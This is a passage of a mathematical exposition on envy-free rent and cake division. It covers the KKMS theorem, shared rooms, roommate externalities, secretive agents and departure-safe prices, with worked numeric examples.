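| Set of rooms | Places | Agents who want one of the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 4 |

The price vector lies in K({2, 3}), so the three pairs cover it. The unbalanced collection of {1, 2} and {1, 3} does not.

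### The KKMS theorem

Lloyd Shapley's 1973 extension of the KKM theorem, known as the KKMS theorem, uses a closed set C(T) for every non-empty set T of corners, instead of one closed set for each corner. For each face, the sets C(T) with all of T in that face must together cover it. Then some point belongs to C(T) for every T in some balanced collection. If only the sets for single corners are non-empty, the balanced collection must include every corner, which gives the KKM theorem.

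Azrieli and Shmaya use a version that Zhou proved in 1994, with open sets G(T) in place of the closed ones. It follows from the fact that a continuous map of the simplex that sends every face into itself is onto:

1. Remove from each G(T) the points at which a room in T is free. The trimmed sets are still open, and they still cover the simplex. Any p lies in the face whose corners are the rooms with positive prices at p, so by assumption it lies in some G(T) with only such rooms in T.

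2. For each T, measure the distance from p to the nearest point outside the trimmed set. This is positive inside the set and zero elsewhere. Divide these distances by their sum to get weights f(T, p) that add up to 1.

3. Send p to the weighted average of the centres of the faces, where the face with corners T has weight f(T, p). Only faces whose rooms all have positive prices at p count, so this map sends every face into itself. It is therefore onto.

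4. Some p goes to the centre of the simplex. The centre of the face T has the coordinate 1/|T| for each of its |T| rooms. If there are k rooms, this means that for every room the numbers f(T, p)/|T|, added up over the sets T that contain it, make 1/k. Multiplied by k, they are the weights of a balanced collection, and p lies in all its sets.

To apply this to rent, let G(T) be the set of prices at which too few agents want the rooms in T, which is the complement of K(T). Suppose that at every price vector, some set of rooms with positive prices had too little demand. Then the sets G(T) would meet Zhou's condition, so some price vector would lie in G(T) for every T in some balanced collection. But the sets K(T) for that collection cover the simplex, so no price vector can lie outside all of them.

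Hence there is a price vector p\* at which every set of rooms with positive prices has enough demand. Any set that includes a free room also has enough demand, because all n agents like that room. By Hall's theorem, we can therefore fill every room with agents who like it at p\*.

### Workers, factories and wages

The product construction by Meunier and Su gives a second direct proof. We put weight 1/n on each agent and cᵣ/n on room r. The cyclic rule renames the rooms, so each capacity has to move with its room. In the resulting graph of agents and the rooms they named, the edges at the rooms in T have total weight c(T)/n. Each agent's edges have total weight 1/n, so at least c(T) agents have an edge to T. This is the condition for filling the house, and taking the usual limit makes the prices exact.

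Meunier and Su used these weights for a theorem about wages. A company has m workers and n factories, and it wants kⱼ workers at factory j, with the kⱼ adding up to m. It pays everyone at factory j the same wage xⱼ, and the total wage bill k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ must equal a fixed budget B. How much a worker likes a factory may depend on the wages at all the factories, but it must vary continuously with them, and a worker must place no value on a factory that pays nothing. Meunier and Su proved that the company can choose wages and send exactly kⱼ workers to each factory j so that nobody would prefer another factory.

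The simplex now represents the shares of the budget. If factory j gets the share yⱼ, each of its workers earns B·yⱼ/kⱼ. At every vertex, each worker names a factory he likes best. He never needs to name a factory with a zero share, because it pays nothing. Even if every factory is worth nothing to him, he can name one that pays. The answers therefore form Sperner labellings without any renaming. The rest of the proof is the same as for shared rooms, with weights 1/m for workers and kⱼ/m for factories.

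### Cakes, chores and markets

Azrieli and Shmaya had already studied a similar problem, dividing chores such as administrative work in an academic department. Each chore needs a given number of people and comes with a sum of money for them, and nobody likes a chore that pays nothing. Cake division is similar, since nobody likes an empty piece. In both problems the coordinates measure something the agents want more of, money or cake, whereas tenants want to pay less.

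To convert these problems into rent division, Azrieli and Shmaya place a smaller, inverted copy of the simplex inside the original. With k chores, a vector p of shares becomes the price vector q with

qᵣ = (1 − pᵣ)/(k − 1).

A large share becomes a low price, so the shares 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become the prices 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. Inside the small copy, an agent's preferred rooms at q are his preferred chores at p. Outside it, he likes every room that costs at most 1/k. On its boundary, he likes the rooms that meet either description. These preferences satisfy the assumptions for rent, so envy-free prices exist.

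Those prices must lie inside the small copy, because an envy-free assignment has to fill every room, and everywhere else there is a room nobody likes. Outside the copy, some room costs more than 1/(k − 1), and nobody likes that room. On the boundary, some room costs exactly 1/(k − 1). That room is too expensive to count as a cheap room, and it corresponds to a chore that pays nothing, so nobody likes it either. Inside the copy, all choices are the agents' real ones, and converting the prices back into shares solves the original problem.

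For instance, suppose a department has 1,200 dollars to pay two people to mark exams and one to run admissions. Three lecturers would choose admissions over marking if it paid at least 100, 250 and 400 dollars more, respectively. If the department pays 350 dollars to each marker and 500 for admissions, admissions pays 150 dollars more, so the first lecturer chooses admissions and the other two choose marking.

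The same conversion extends Gale's theorem on markets to any number of units of each good. The prices need not add up to a fixed total, but each lies between 0 and a maximum, which we scale to 1, and no one buys a good at the maximum price. Azrieli and Shmaya consider only the price vectors at which at least one good is free, and match them continuously with the points of the simplex, for example by giving good r a share proportional to 1 − pᵣ. A good at the maximum price then has a share of zero, like an unpaid chore. So if the number of buyers equals the total number of units, there are prices at which every good has exactly as many buyers as units.

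### Tenants who care whom they live with

In all these results, an agent chooses a room based only on its label and the list of prices. Azrieli and Shmaya allow the agent to treat a room's price as a sign of who will live there, but he cannot respond to the people who actually move in, which is a severe restriction when people share a bedroom.

*Fairness and externalities* (Velez 2016) lets agents care about what everyone else gets, although each agent still has a room to himself. An outcome is fair if nobody prefers the outcome in which he swaps his room and payment with another person, a test that goes back to Duncan Foley in 1967. Velez extended Su's method to prove that fair outcomes exist under two main conditions. First, an agent may care which rooms and payments the others have, but not which person has which. Second, for at least n − 1 agents, there must be enough money to compensate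 them for missing a room they want.

An example by Velez, restated here in terms of rent, shows that the first condition matters. Agent 3 cares only about what he pays. Agent 2 would pay 1 dollar more for the corner room than for any other. Agent 1 has no favourite room, but suffers a loss worth 2 dollars if agent 2 has the corner room.

Suppose nobody wants to swap. Agent 3 pays no more than the others. Agent 1 must pay the same as agent 3, or he would want to swap with him. Agent 2 must have the corner room, because otherwise he could swap into it without paying more. He pays at most 1 dollar more than agent 1, or he would want to swap with agent 1. But then agent 1 wants to swap with agent 2, because he would pay at most 1 dollar more and avoid a loss of 2 dollars. So no division of the rent is envy-free, whatever the total.

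Nakada (2018), in *Envy-free allocation of indivisible goods with money and externalities*, found that an envy-free outcome may not exist even with a single object. None exists if the effects on others are strong enough and only some of the agents can enjoy them.

With roommates, a swap also changes the lives of the two people left behind. Huang, Kitch and Melas-Kyriazi (2024), in *Rent Division with Picky Roommates*, give an example with four people in two double rooms, where the choice of room does not matter. The values they put on living with each other are:

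| | with 1 | with 2 | with 3 | with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | – | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Person 2 | 3 | – | 6 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | – | 11 |
| Person 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | – |

Pairing person 1 with 4 and person 2 with 3 gives the highest total value, 28. But if persons 1 and 3 swapped places, person 1's value would rise by 4 and person 3's by 5. They would also swap rents, so any difference between their rents would add to one person's gain and reduce the other's by the same amount. Their gains therefore add up to 9 at any rents, so at least one of them envies the other.

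Huang and colleagues concluded that an assignment with the highest total value may have no envy-free prices. In fact, their example has no envy-free solution at all, since the other two pairings fail for the same reason:

| Pairing | Total value | A swap that rents cannot prevent | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 28 | persons 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 27 | persons 2 and 4 | 3 and 7 |
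| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 18 | persons 1 and 2 | 6 and 0 |

When quasilinear agents do not care about roommates, a swap with a positive total gain raises the total value, so no such swap exists in an assignment with the highest total value. Here the first swap in the table hurts persons 4 and 2, who lose their roommates, 7 and 3. The total value falls by 1, although both people who swap are better off.

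A weaker kind of fairness is always possible. Huang and colleagues treat the people in a room as a single agent, who values each room at the sum of their individual values. For any fixed grouping, there are then prices at which no group would gain in total by moving to another room and paying its price. In *Assignment and Pricing in Roommate Market*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2016) had earlier found prices that are envy-free for each room when 2n people share n double rooms. In their model, each person values every room and every possible roommate. Finding the assignment with the highest total value is then NP-hard, but they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one with at least two thirds of that value.

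An allocation can be envy-free between groups and still leave considerable envy between people. Suppose two couples rent two double rooms and refuse to be separated. In the first couple, one partner values room 1 at 10 dollars more than room 2, and the other values room 2 at 10 dollars more than room 1. The second couple are indifferent between the rooms. If the rooms have equal prices, neither couple as a whole gains by moving. But one partner in the first couple is always in the room they value less, and would gain 10 dollars by swapping places with someone in the second couple, who would lose nothing. No matter how each couple splits its rent, one of these two people envies the other. Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem avoids this problem because it allows partners to be placed in different rooms.

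Couples also cause difficulties when there is no rent to divide. Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2025), in *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups*, study couples who divide indivisible goods, such as weeks in a jointly owned cottage, where both partners enjoy everything the couple gets. They look for a division in which each person finds their couple's share at least as good as any other couple's share with one suitable item removed. Such a division always exists for two couples, but may not exist for three or more.

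Leng and Roy (2025), in *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities*, remove the rent from the model of Chan and colleagues and look for stable assignments instead of envy-free ones. In a 2-person stable assignment, no two people in different rooms would both gain by swapping places. Some houses have no such assignment, and Chan and colleagues had proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. In a 4-person stable assignment, no swap would benefit all four people involved, the two who swap and their roommates. A 4-person stable assignment always exists, and Leng and Roy find one by letting people choose in a fixed order. The first person picks a roommate and a room, then the next person without a room does the same. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, but a person picked by someone else chooses neither roommate nor room.

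## Can the rent be fixed before the last agent's preferences are known?

Tenants often have to agree on the rent before they find the last person to move in. Asada and colleagues proved that they can do this without risking envy. Suppose n − 1 of the n agents meet Su's three assumptions, and nobody knows the preferences of the last one, the secretive agent. Then there is a price vector at which, whichever room the secretive agent takes, the others can divide the remaining rooms so that each gets one of his preferred rooms.

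The secretive agent chooses first, so he can take the room he likes best at those prices, and he envies nobody. Nobody envies him either, because each of the others gets a preferred room, which they like at least as much as any other room, including his. The secretive agent only has to find some room acceptable at the announced prices, and he need not be miserly or have closed preferences. The theorem therefore strengthens Su's, since only n − 1 agents have to meet the assumptions.

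With two rooms, this is the old rule that one person divides and the other chooses. Larry sets his prices of 600 and 400 dollars, and Moe picks a room. When there are three rooms and Curly is the third tenant, Larry and Moe have to set the prices together. If their tastes differ, there are usually no prices at which both of them like all three rooms equally, but they don't need such prices.

### Three rooms for 900 dollars

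Agents A and B are quasilinear and rent a three-room house for 900 dollars with an unknown third agent. A values the rooms at 550, 350 and 100 dollars, and B values them at 400, 400 and 200. They set the prices at 500, 300 and 100:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| A's value minus price | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B's value minus price | −100 | 100 | 100 |

A prefers rooms 1 and 2, and B prefers rooms 2 and 3. This covers all three choices of the third agent:

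| Third agent takes | A takes | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| room 1 | room 2 | room 3 |
| room 2 | room 1 | room 3 |
| room 3 | room 1 | room 2 |

A is not miserly, since he would rather pay 400 dollars for room 1 than have room 3 for free. That matters for proving that suitable prices exist, but not for checking prices we already have.

### Turning two answers into one label

For three rooms, Frick and colleagues reduce the theorem to the ordinary Sperner lemma. Kelsey Houston-Edwards, a coauthor, first presented this proof in an episode of the web series *PBS Infinite Series*.

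Cut the price triangle into small triangles, and ask both Larry and Moe to name a preferred room at every vertex. Where several rooms are free, both follow the cyclic rule from the proof of Su's theorem. Then replace each pair of answers with a single label:

| Larry's and Moe's answers | Label | Room nobody names | Room somebody names |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2), (2, 3) or (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
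| (3, 3), (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On the boundary, both men name the same free room, and the new label in the table is that room's number minus one, with 1 becoming 3. The proof of Su's theorem uses the same shift, so the new labels form a Sperner labelling, and some small triangle has all three labels.

The last two columns show why this triangle works. Larry or Moe named each of the three rooms at one of its vertices. Each room also has a vertex where neither of them named it, so neither man named the same room at all three vertices. Each therefore likes at least two rooms, and between them they like all three. Whichever room Curly takes, each man still likes at least one of the two left, and each of those rooms is liked by at least one of them, so they can each take a room they like.

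We can use the same rule with more rooms, labelling a vertex k if nobody names room k but somebody names room k + 1. In a fully labelled cell, each known agent still likes two rooms, and somebody likes each room. With four rooms this is no longer enough, because A and B might both like only rooms 1 and 2 while a third known agent likes rooms 3 and 4. If the secretive agent then takes room 1, A and B both want room 2.

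### One room to spare

Prices work whichever room the secretive agent takes if and only if, at those prices, any k of the known agents like at least k + 1 rooms between them. If some group of k agents liked only k rooms, the secretive agent could take one of those rooms and leave k − 1 for k people. If every group of k likes at least k + 1 rooms, it still likes at least k after any one room is taken, and Hall's theorem gives an assignment. *Fair Division with a Secretive Agent* (Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi, 2018) states this condition.

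The condition appeared earlier in *Waste Makes Haste* (2015), in a cake-cutting procedure where two preferred pieces for each known agent are enough. The order of the cuts ensures that every group includes an agent who likes a piece that nobody else in the group likes, so the agents cannot all prefer the same pieces.

We find such prices for n rooms by using the averaging or product map with weight 1/(n − 1) on each known agent and 1/n on each room. In the resulting table of weights, each known agent's row adds up to 1/(n − 1) and each room's column adds up to 1/n.

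Take any k agents, and let s be the number of rooms they named in the cell. Their rows add up to k/(n − 1), and all of this weight lies in s columns that add up to s/n. So

s ≥ kn/(n − 1) = k + k/(n − 1).

This is more than k, and s is a whole number, so s is at least k + 1.

The usual limit argument then gives a single price vector at which each known agent prefers all the rooms on his list. These prices work for all n choices the secretive agent can make, though the assignment changes with his choice.

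Frick and colleagues asked whether the theorem extends to shared rooms. It does, if we give room r the weight cᵣ/n instead of 1/n. Then the rooms named by any k agents have at least k + 1 places in total. The secretive agent takes one place, and Hall's theorem lets us assign the others to the remaining places.

In the earlier example of a house with a double and a single room for 1,200 dollars, if the tenants who would pay 100 and 250 dollars more for the single set the prices without the newcomer, they should charge about 567 dollars for the single and 317 for a place in the double, a difference of 250. The first tenant then prefers the double, and the second is indifferent. If the newcomer takes the single, they share the double. If he takes a place in the double, the second tenant moves into the single.

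### From cake to rent

The theorem comes from cake-cutting. In 1980, Walter Stromquist and D. R. Woodall independently proved that n people can always cut a cake into n connected pieces and share them without envy. Woodall also proved that the cut can be chosen without knowing one person's preferences. Asada and colleagues rediscovered this result in 2016, with a much simpler proof, during a summer research programme for undergraduates at Cornell University. Meunier and Su report that the group did not know of Woodall's work. In one of the group's examples, guests cut a birthday cake before presenting it to the birthday girl, who picks first.

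Their main tool is a stronger form of Gale's colourful KKM theorem, with n − 1 people instead of n, each with a KKM covering by n sets. It gives a single point such that, whichever of the numbers 1 to n we leave out, we can assign the other numbers to the people, one each, so that the point lies in each person's set with their assigned number.

To prove it, they build a table with a row for each known person, as Gale did. Each row adds up to 1, and each column to (n − 1)/n. They then add a row for the secretive person with 1/n in every column, in effect treating that person as someone who likes everything equally. All rows and columns now add up to 1, so by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, the table is a weighted average of one-to-one matchings of people with columns. Since every entry in the extra row is positive, for each column at least one of these matchings gives that column to the secretive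 person and gives everyone else a column in which they have a positive entry.

Asada and colleagues also proved the dual version for rent, but their argument does not show how to find the prices. Frick and colleagues then gave the elementary proof, which also yields an algorithm.

### Two possible rooms for each agent

When the known agents agree on the prices, they cannot yet know which rooms they will get. In the 900-dollar house, A gets room 2 if the third agent takes room 1, and otherwise gets room 1. If the others promised room 1 to A in advance, the third agent might want it too.

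However, we can tell each known agent two rooms in advance, one of which he is sure to get. Panina and Živaljević (2021) proved this for cake in *Envy-free division in the presence of a dragon*, with a dragon in the role of the secretive agent. For rent, it follows from the product construction. The graph of n − 1 agents and n rooms has at most 2n − 2 edges, and every agent needs at least two, so each has exactly two.

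We can draw each room as a point and each agent except the secretive one as a line between his two rooms. A closed loop of k lines would touch only k rooms, but any k of these agents together like at least k + 1. So there are no loops, and the n − 1 lines join the n points into a tree, in which exactly one route connects any two rooms. When the secretive agent takes a room, every other agent takes the end of his line that is farther from it. Each remaining room then goes to exactly one agent, the one whose line is the first step on the route from that room to the secretive agent's room.

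In the 900-dollar house, the tree is a path from room 1 through room 2 to room 3. The line between rooms 1 and 2 represents A, and the line between rooms 2 and 3 represents B. If the third agent is equally likely to take any room, A has a two-thirds chance of getting room 1, and B has a two-thirds chance of getting room 3.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a backup scheme. A could move into room 1 at once, with room 2 as his backup. B could move into room 2, with room 3 as his backup. If the third agent wants room 3, nobody has to move. If he wants room 2, B moves to room 3. If he wants room 1, A moves to room 2 and B moves to room 3.

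### The advantage of keeping quiet

To allow for every choice of the secretive agent, the prices must leave each known agent indifferent between at least two rooms, so they cannot be adjusted. Any price from 600 to 700 dollars for room 1 is envy-free if Larry knows Moe's preferences, but only 600 dollars works if he does not. Moe takes room 1, so 600 dollars is the best of these prices for him.

The same holds in larger houses if the known agents are quasilinear. Let p be prices that work for every choice of the secretive agent, and let q be any other prices, with the same total, at which the known agents envy nobody. Then the room that the secretive agent gets at q costs more at q than at p.

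To see this, consider the rooms whose prices rise the most from p to q. Their prices do rise, because p and q differ but have the same total. Let s be the number of other rooms. At p, at least s known agents like one of these other rooms. Otherwise, at least n − s known agents would like only the n − s rooms with the largest rise and would need all of them, leaving none for the secretive agent. At q, those s or more agents would feel envy in any room with the largest rise, because a room they liked at least as much at p is now cheaper relative to it. So they fill the s other rooms, and the secretive agent has to take a room with the largest rise.

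Suppose the third agent in the 900-dollar house values the rooms at 600, 200 and 100 dollars. At prices of 500, 300 and 100, he takes room 1. If he had told A and B his values, they could have set the prices at 540, 280 and 80. He would still take room 1, A would take room 2, B would take room 3, and nobody would envy anyone, but he would pay 40 dollars more. Lying would not help him either, because the proof does not use his preferences.

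### When several pieces disappear

No prices the others announce can guarantee an envy-free outcome if two people keep their preferences secret, because both may want the same room and no other. *How to share a cake with a secret agent* (2018) makes the same point about a weaker standard, under which each of n people should get at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation. If two secret agents put all the value on the same piece, one of them gets nothing of value.

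Meunier and Su ask instead how many pieces of a cake can disappear before the known agents choose. For m people with known preferences and a cake cut into n pieces, they give each person weight 1/m and each piece weight 1/n. With some cut, any k people then like, between them, at least kn/m pieces, which is at least k + (n − m)/m. So any (n − m)/m pieces, rounded up, can disappear. With two people and five pieces, any two pieces can disappear. With one person, all but one can, because some cut makes that person indifferent among all the pieces.

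Meunier and Su conjecture that no larger number would always work, and they prove this for two people and four pieces, where the formula allows the loss of one piece. If any two of the four pieces could disappear, each person would need at least three equally good favorites, because someone with only one or two could lose them all.

Suppose the first person cares only about length, and the second only about how much of the left half of the cake a piece contains. For the first person to like three of the four pieces best, the three longest must be equally long, so each is between a quarter and a third of the cake. At least one of them lies entirely in the left half. The third piece from the left extends into the right half, and the fourth lies entirely within it. Neither is longer than the long piece in the left half, so the second person likes both less than that piece. He therefore likes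 at most two pieces best.

Two quasilinear agents give a simpler counterexample for a four-room house. Agent A values all the rooms equally, and agent B values each one differently. If each agent had three equally good favorite rooms at the same prices, they would share at least two of them. A would be indifferent between those two only if their prices were equal, while B would be indifferent only if their prices differed.

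Meunier and Su note that their result carries over to rent, but state only the cases in which the numbers of agents and rooms differ by one. If at least two agents are known and there are at least two more rooms than known agents, the result for miserly agents is trivial. With two known agents and six rooms, for example, the formula allows any two rooms to disappear. But if we charge the whole rent for room 6, the other five rooms are free and everyone likes all of them. Any three rooms can then disappear and still leave a free room for each of the two agents.

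### Dragons and empty pieces

All the cake theorems above assume that nobody prefers an empty piece, an assumption that fails if, say, parts of the cake are burnt. Meunier and Zerbib (2018), in *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces*, thought it reasonable to expect a secretive version in this setting too, but could not prove it with their method. Their proof finds a cell whose labels make a certain determinant non-zero, whereas the secretive version needs a cell whose image contains the centre of the simplex.

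Panina and Živaljević proved it by a different topological method when the number of pieces is a prime power, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. They assume that each player's choice depends only on the non-empty pieces and that he treats all empty pieces alike. Each known player can again learn in advance which two pieces he might get. *Cooperative envy-free division* (2023) has a related theorem for prime powers, in which the players put the pieces on plates and the dragon takes a plate.

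The restriction to prime powers is unavoidable. Sergey Avvakumov and Roman Karasev had shown that for any other number of people, such as six, an envy-free division may not exist even when everyone's preferences are known.

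## Can the rent be fixed before it is known who will leave?

Suppose that n + 1 people want to rent a house with n rooms, but exactly one of them will get a job in another city and move away. Meunier and Su proved that the group can agree on the rent before learning who will leave. If all n + 1 agents meet Su's three assumptions, there is a price vector at which, whoever leaves, the other n can divide the rooms so that each gets one of his preferred rooms. We call such prices departure-safe.

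Meunier and Su were the first to prove this, for rent and for cake. They compare it to the television show *Survivor*, in which a group votes one member off an island each evening. In the morning, the group can cut a cake into one fewer piece than there are members, and whoever is voted off, the rest can share the pieces without envy.

Take three agents and a two-room house that costs 1,000 dollars. Compared with room 2, agent A would pay 100 dollars more for room 1, B would pay 200 more and C would pay 400 more. They set the difference at the median, 200, so room 1 costs 600 and room 2 costs 400. A then prefers room 2, C prefers room 1, and B is indifferent:

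| Who leaves | Room 1 goes to | Room 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B | C | A |
| C | B | A |

If the three knew who was leaving, they would have more choice. Without A, any difference from 200 to 400 is envy-free. Without B, the range is 100 to 400, and without C it is 100 to 200. Only 200 lies in all three ranges.

### Two candidates for every room

For the secretive agent, any k of the known agents had to like at least k + 1 rooms between them. Here the roles of agents and rooms are swapped, so for any j rooms, at least j + 1 agents must like one or more of them. If only j agents did, one of them could leave, and at most j − 1 of the remaining agents would like any of those j rooms. The n agents who stay must fill all n rooms, so someone would get a room they do not like. Conversely, if the condition holds, then after any one agent leaves, at least j of the remaining agents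 like one or more of any j rooms. Hall's theorem, applied to the rooms, then gives each room a different agent who likes it.

To find such prices, we use the product map with weight 1/(n + 1) on each agent and 1/n on each room. Take any j rooms, and let t be the number of agents who named at least one of them in the cell. The edges at these rooms have total weight j/n. They all end at the t agents, whose edges have total weight t/(n + 1). So

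t ≥ j(n + 1)/n = j + j/n.

This is more than j, and t is a whole number, so t is at least j + 1. The cyclic rule for free rooms and the limit argument work as before, and the theorem follows.

The graph also shows who might get which room. It has at most 2n edges, and every room needs at least two, so every room has exactly two candidates. Draw each agent as a point and each room as a line between its two candidates. The lines again form a tree, because a closed loop of j rooms would have only j candidates, too few to fill those rooms if one of them left. When an agent leaves, each remaining agent takes the room represented by the first line on the path from them to the agent who left.

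For example, four agents want a three-room house for 1,200 dollars, and the prices are 500, 400 and 300:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Preferred rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 600 | 400 | 300 | 1 |
| B's value | 550 | 450 | 300 | 1 and 2 |
| C's value | 400 | 450 | 350 | 2 and 3 |
| D's value | 450 | 350 | 400 | 3 |

The tree is a path from A to D. If D leaves, A, B and C take rooms 1, 2 and 3, in that order. If A leaves, B, C and D do. A and D know in advance which room they will have if they stay, while B and C each have two possibilities. In other houses one agent may be a candidate for every room. This theorem limits each room to two candidates, but it does not limit each agent to two rooms as the secretive-agent theorem does.

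Panina and Živaljević give a cake version in which the players again prepare a decision tree before the dragon swallows one of them. For a row of indivisible items, *How to cut a discrete cake fairly* (2022) proves an approximate version. Whoever leaves, the others can share the row so that any envy disappears if we ignore one item at the end of the envied share.

### Only one price vector works

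If agents are quasilinear, at most one price vector with a given total is departure-safe. Suppose that p and q are two different departure-safe price vectors with the same total. Let S be the set of s rooms that are cheaper at q than at p. At p, at least s + 1 agents like a room in S. At q, that room is cheaper and no room outside S is, so all these agents strictly prefer some room in S to every room outside it. That leaves at most n − s agents who like any of the n − s rooms outside S, but departure safety requires at least n − s + 1, which is a contradiction. This argument comes from *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to pieces of cake.

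A group of n agents with n rooms can use this to choose among its envy-free prices. It invents an extra tenant, finds the departure-safe prices for all n + 1, and lets the invented tenant leave. Larry accepts room 1 at up to 600 dollars and Moe at up to 700. If the invented tenant switches at 650, the median of the three limits is 650, halfway between Larry's and Moe's. If he switches at 900, the median is Moe's 700.

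Jojić and colleagues add an imaginary player to prove that if a cake problem has exactly two envy-free divisions, at least two players like each piece. Both divisions use the same cut. Suppose only one player liked some piece of it. We add a copy of one of the other players and make a departure-safe cut. If the copy leaves, we have an envy-free division of the original problem, so this must be the same cut. But if the one player who likes the piece leaves, nobody remaining likes it, so the cut would not be departure-safe after all.

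Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues let the person who leaves take an extra piece. To divide a cake among three people, they cut it at a point m. Each person marks where they would halve the part to the left of m, and that part is cut at the median mark. Whichever person leaves, the other two can share the two left-hand pieces without envy. When m is at the left end of the cake, everyone prefers the piece to the right of m, and by the time m reaches the right end, nobody does. At some point along the way, nobody strictly prefers that piece, but someone likes it as much as the better of the other two. That person takes it, and the other two share the rest. They prove the result for five people with a more elaborate form of this step.

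The same step works for rent with quasilinear agents. We add a room and raise its price from zero to the whole rent, while keeping the prices of the old rooms departure-safe for the rest of the rent. At some price, one agent is indifferent between the new room and his best old room, and nobody strictly prefers the new room. That agent takes the new room, and the others fill the old rooms.

### When several people leave

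With m agents and n rooms, we put weight 1/m on each agent and 1/n on each room. At least jm/n agents then like one or more of any j rooms, and

jm/n = j + j(m − n)/n ≥ j + (m − n)/n.

So any (m − n)/n agents, rounded up, can leave, and n of those who stay can fill the house without envying each other. Anyone left over gets no room. With two rooms, a group of three or four can lose any one member, and a group of five or six can lose any two. Meunier and Su state this bound for cake division and note that a version for rent follows.

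With four agents and two rooms, there may be no rents that remain envy-free whichever two agents leave. Suppose D joins A, B and C, and would pay 500 dollars more for room 1 than for room 2. If room 1 costs 300 dollars more, A and B want room 2, and C and D want room 1. If C and D then leave, nobody wants room 1. At a difference of 200 dollars, B accepts either room, but if A and B leave, C and D both want room 1. No other difference works either. At most one of the four agents can be indifferent at any given difference, so the numbers of agents who accept room 1 and room 2 add up to at most five. One of the rooms is therefore acceptable to at most two agents, and both of them may leave.

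Meunier and Su give the example of a cake with two pieces and four people who would halve it at different points. Here too, they conjecture that their bound is the best possible. There seems to be no published proof, but we can prove it by counting edges.

If any s agents can leave, at least s + 1 agents must like each room, so there are at least n(s + 1) pairs of an agent and a room he likes. We choose agents who cannot form that many pairs. We assign a different prime to each pair of an agent and a room, and each agent prefers the rooms for which his prime times the price is smallest. This product is zero only for free rooms, so the agents are miserly, and their preferences are closed. If any room were free, nobody would take the rooms that cost something, so all prices must be positive.

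Draw a line between every agent and every room he likes. Suppose that some lines formed a closed loop. Each agent on it is indifferent between two rooms on it, so his prime times the price is the same for both. Multiply these equations together, one for each agent on the loop. Every price appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves two equal products of entirely different primes. That is impossible, so there are no loops, and m + n points without loops have at most m + n − 1 lines. Hence

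n(s + 1) ≤ m + n − 1, or s ≤ (m − 1)/n.

The largest whole number that satisfies this is (m − n)/n rounded up, which is Meunier and Su's bound.

For cake, let each person prefer the pieces for which his prime times the length is largest. The same count then proves the conjecture, including the part about how many pieces can disappear. These people care about a piece's place in the row as well as its length, which Meunier and Su's assumptions allow. The count does not settle whether more departures are possible if everyone's value for a stretch of cake doesn't depend on the other cuts.

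A group also cannot always guard against a secretive agent and a departure at once. Suppose that Curly keeps his preferences secret and will pick one of two rooms first, and that either Larry or Moe will leave. Whoever stays has to accept the room Curly doesn't pick, so the same prices must make both Larry and Moe indifferent between the rooms. No prices do this, because Larry is indifferent only when room 1 costs 600 dollars and Moe only when it costs 700.

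### Applicants who may refuse every room

So far, every agent has accepted some room at any prices. Soberón (2021), in *Fair distributions for more participants than allocations*, lets applicants refuse every room. There are m applicants for n rooms, and at every price vector at least n applicants must accept some room, though not necessarily the same n each time. Soberón also assumes that preferences are closed and that, if a room is free, an applicant accepts only free rooms or none at all. Under these assumptions, there are prices at which n applicants can each be given a different room that they accept. If m = n, every applicant must accept some room at every price vector, and the result is Su's theorem.

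For example, suppose Larry has two rivals for the two-room house. One accepts the cheaper room only if it costs 400 dollars or less. The other distrusts low prices and accepts the cheaper room only if it costs at least 350. The first refuses both rooms if they cost 500 each, and the second refuses both if they cost 800 and 200, but at any prices at least one of them accepts the cheaper room. If room 1 costs 600 and room 2 costs 400, Larry takes room 1 and either rival would take room 2.

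Soberón's proof uses a table like Gale's. An applicant's row adds up to 1 if they accept some room and is zero if they refuse everything. If at least r applicants are willing at every price vector, the whole table adds up to at least r. Soberón rescales the map from price vectors to column sums so that its values stay in the simplex, and finds a price vector where all the column sums are equal. Each column then adds up to at least r/n. Since no applicant contributes more than 1, for any j rooms at least jr/n applicants accept at least one of them.

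When r = n, this is Hall's condition. When r = n + 1, there is one more taker than needed, so any one applicant can drop out. In general, any ⌈(r − n)/n⌉ applicants can drop out. Soberón writes out the results on departures for cake and says they also hold for rent.

Soberón's theorem relies on a covering theorem for the simplex, and he asked whether that covering theorem extends to other polytopes. McGinnis and Zerbib (2021), in *A Sparse colorful polytopal KKM Theorem*, proved that it does and applied the extension to dividing several cakes. Suppose two cakes are each cut into n pieces and everyone wants one piece of each. If at least 2n − 1 people like some pair of non-empty pieces in every division, some division gives n people a favourite pair each. McGinnis (2024), in *Matroid colorings of KKM covers*, proved a more general theorem that includes both results.

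### An extra agent in a house with shared rooms

As with the secretive agent, shared rooms only need different weights. Let n + 1 agents apply for a house whose capacities add up to n. Put weight 1/(n + 1) on each agent and cᵣ/n on room r. If t agents named at least one of the rooms in a set T, then

t ≥ c(T)(n + 1)/n = c(T) + c(T)/n.

So at least c(T) + 1 agents like a room in T. At least c(T) of them remain after any one agent leaves, so every room can be filled. The same room weights left one spare place in the case of the secretive agent. Meunier and Su used such weights to assign workers to factories. They do not state the result for weights combined with a departure, but it follows from their construction.

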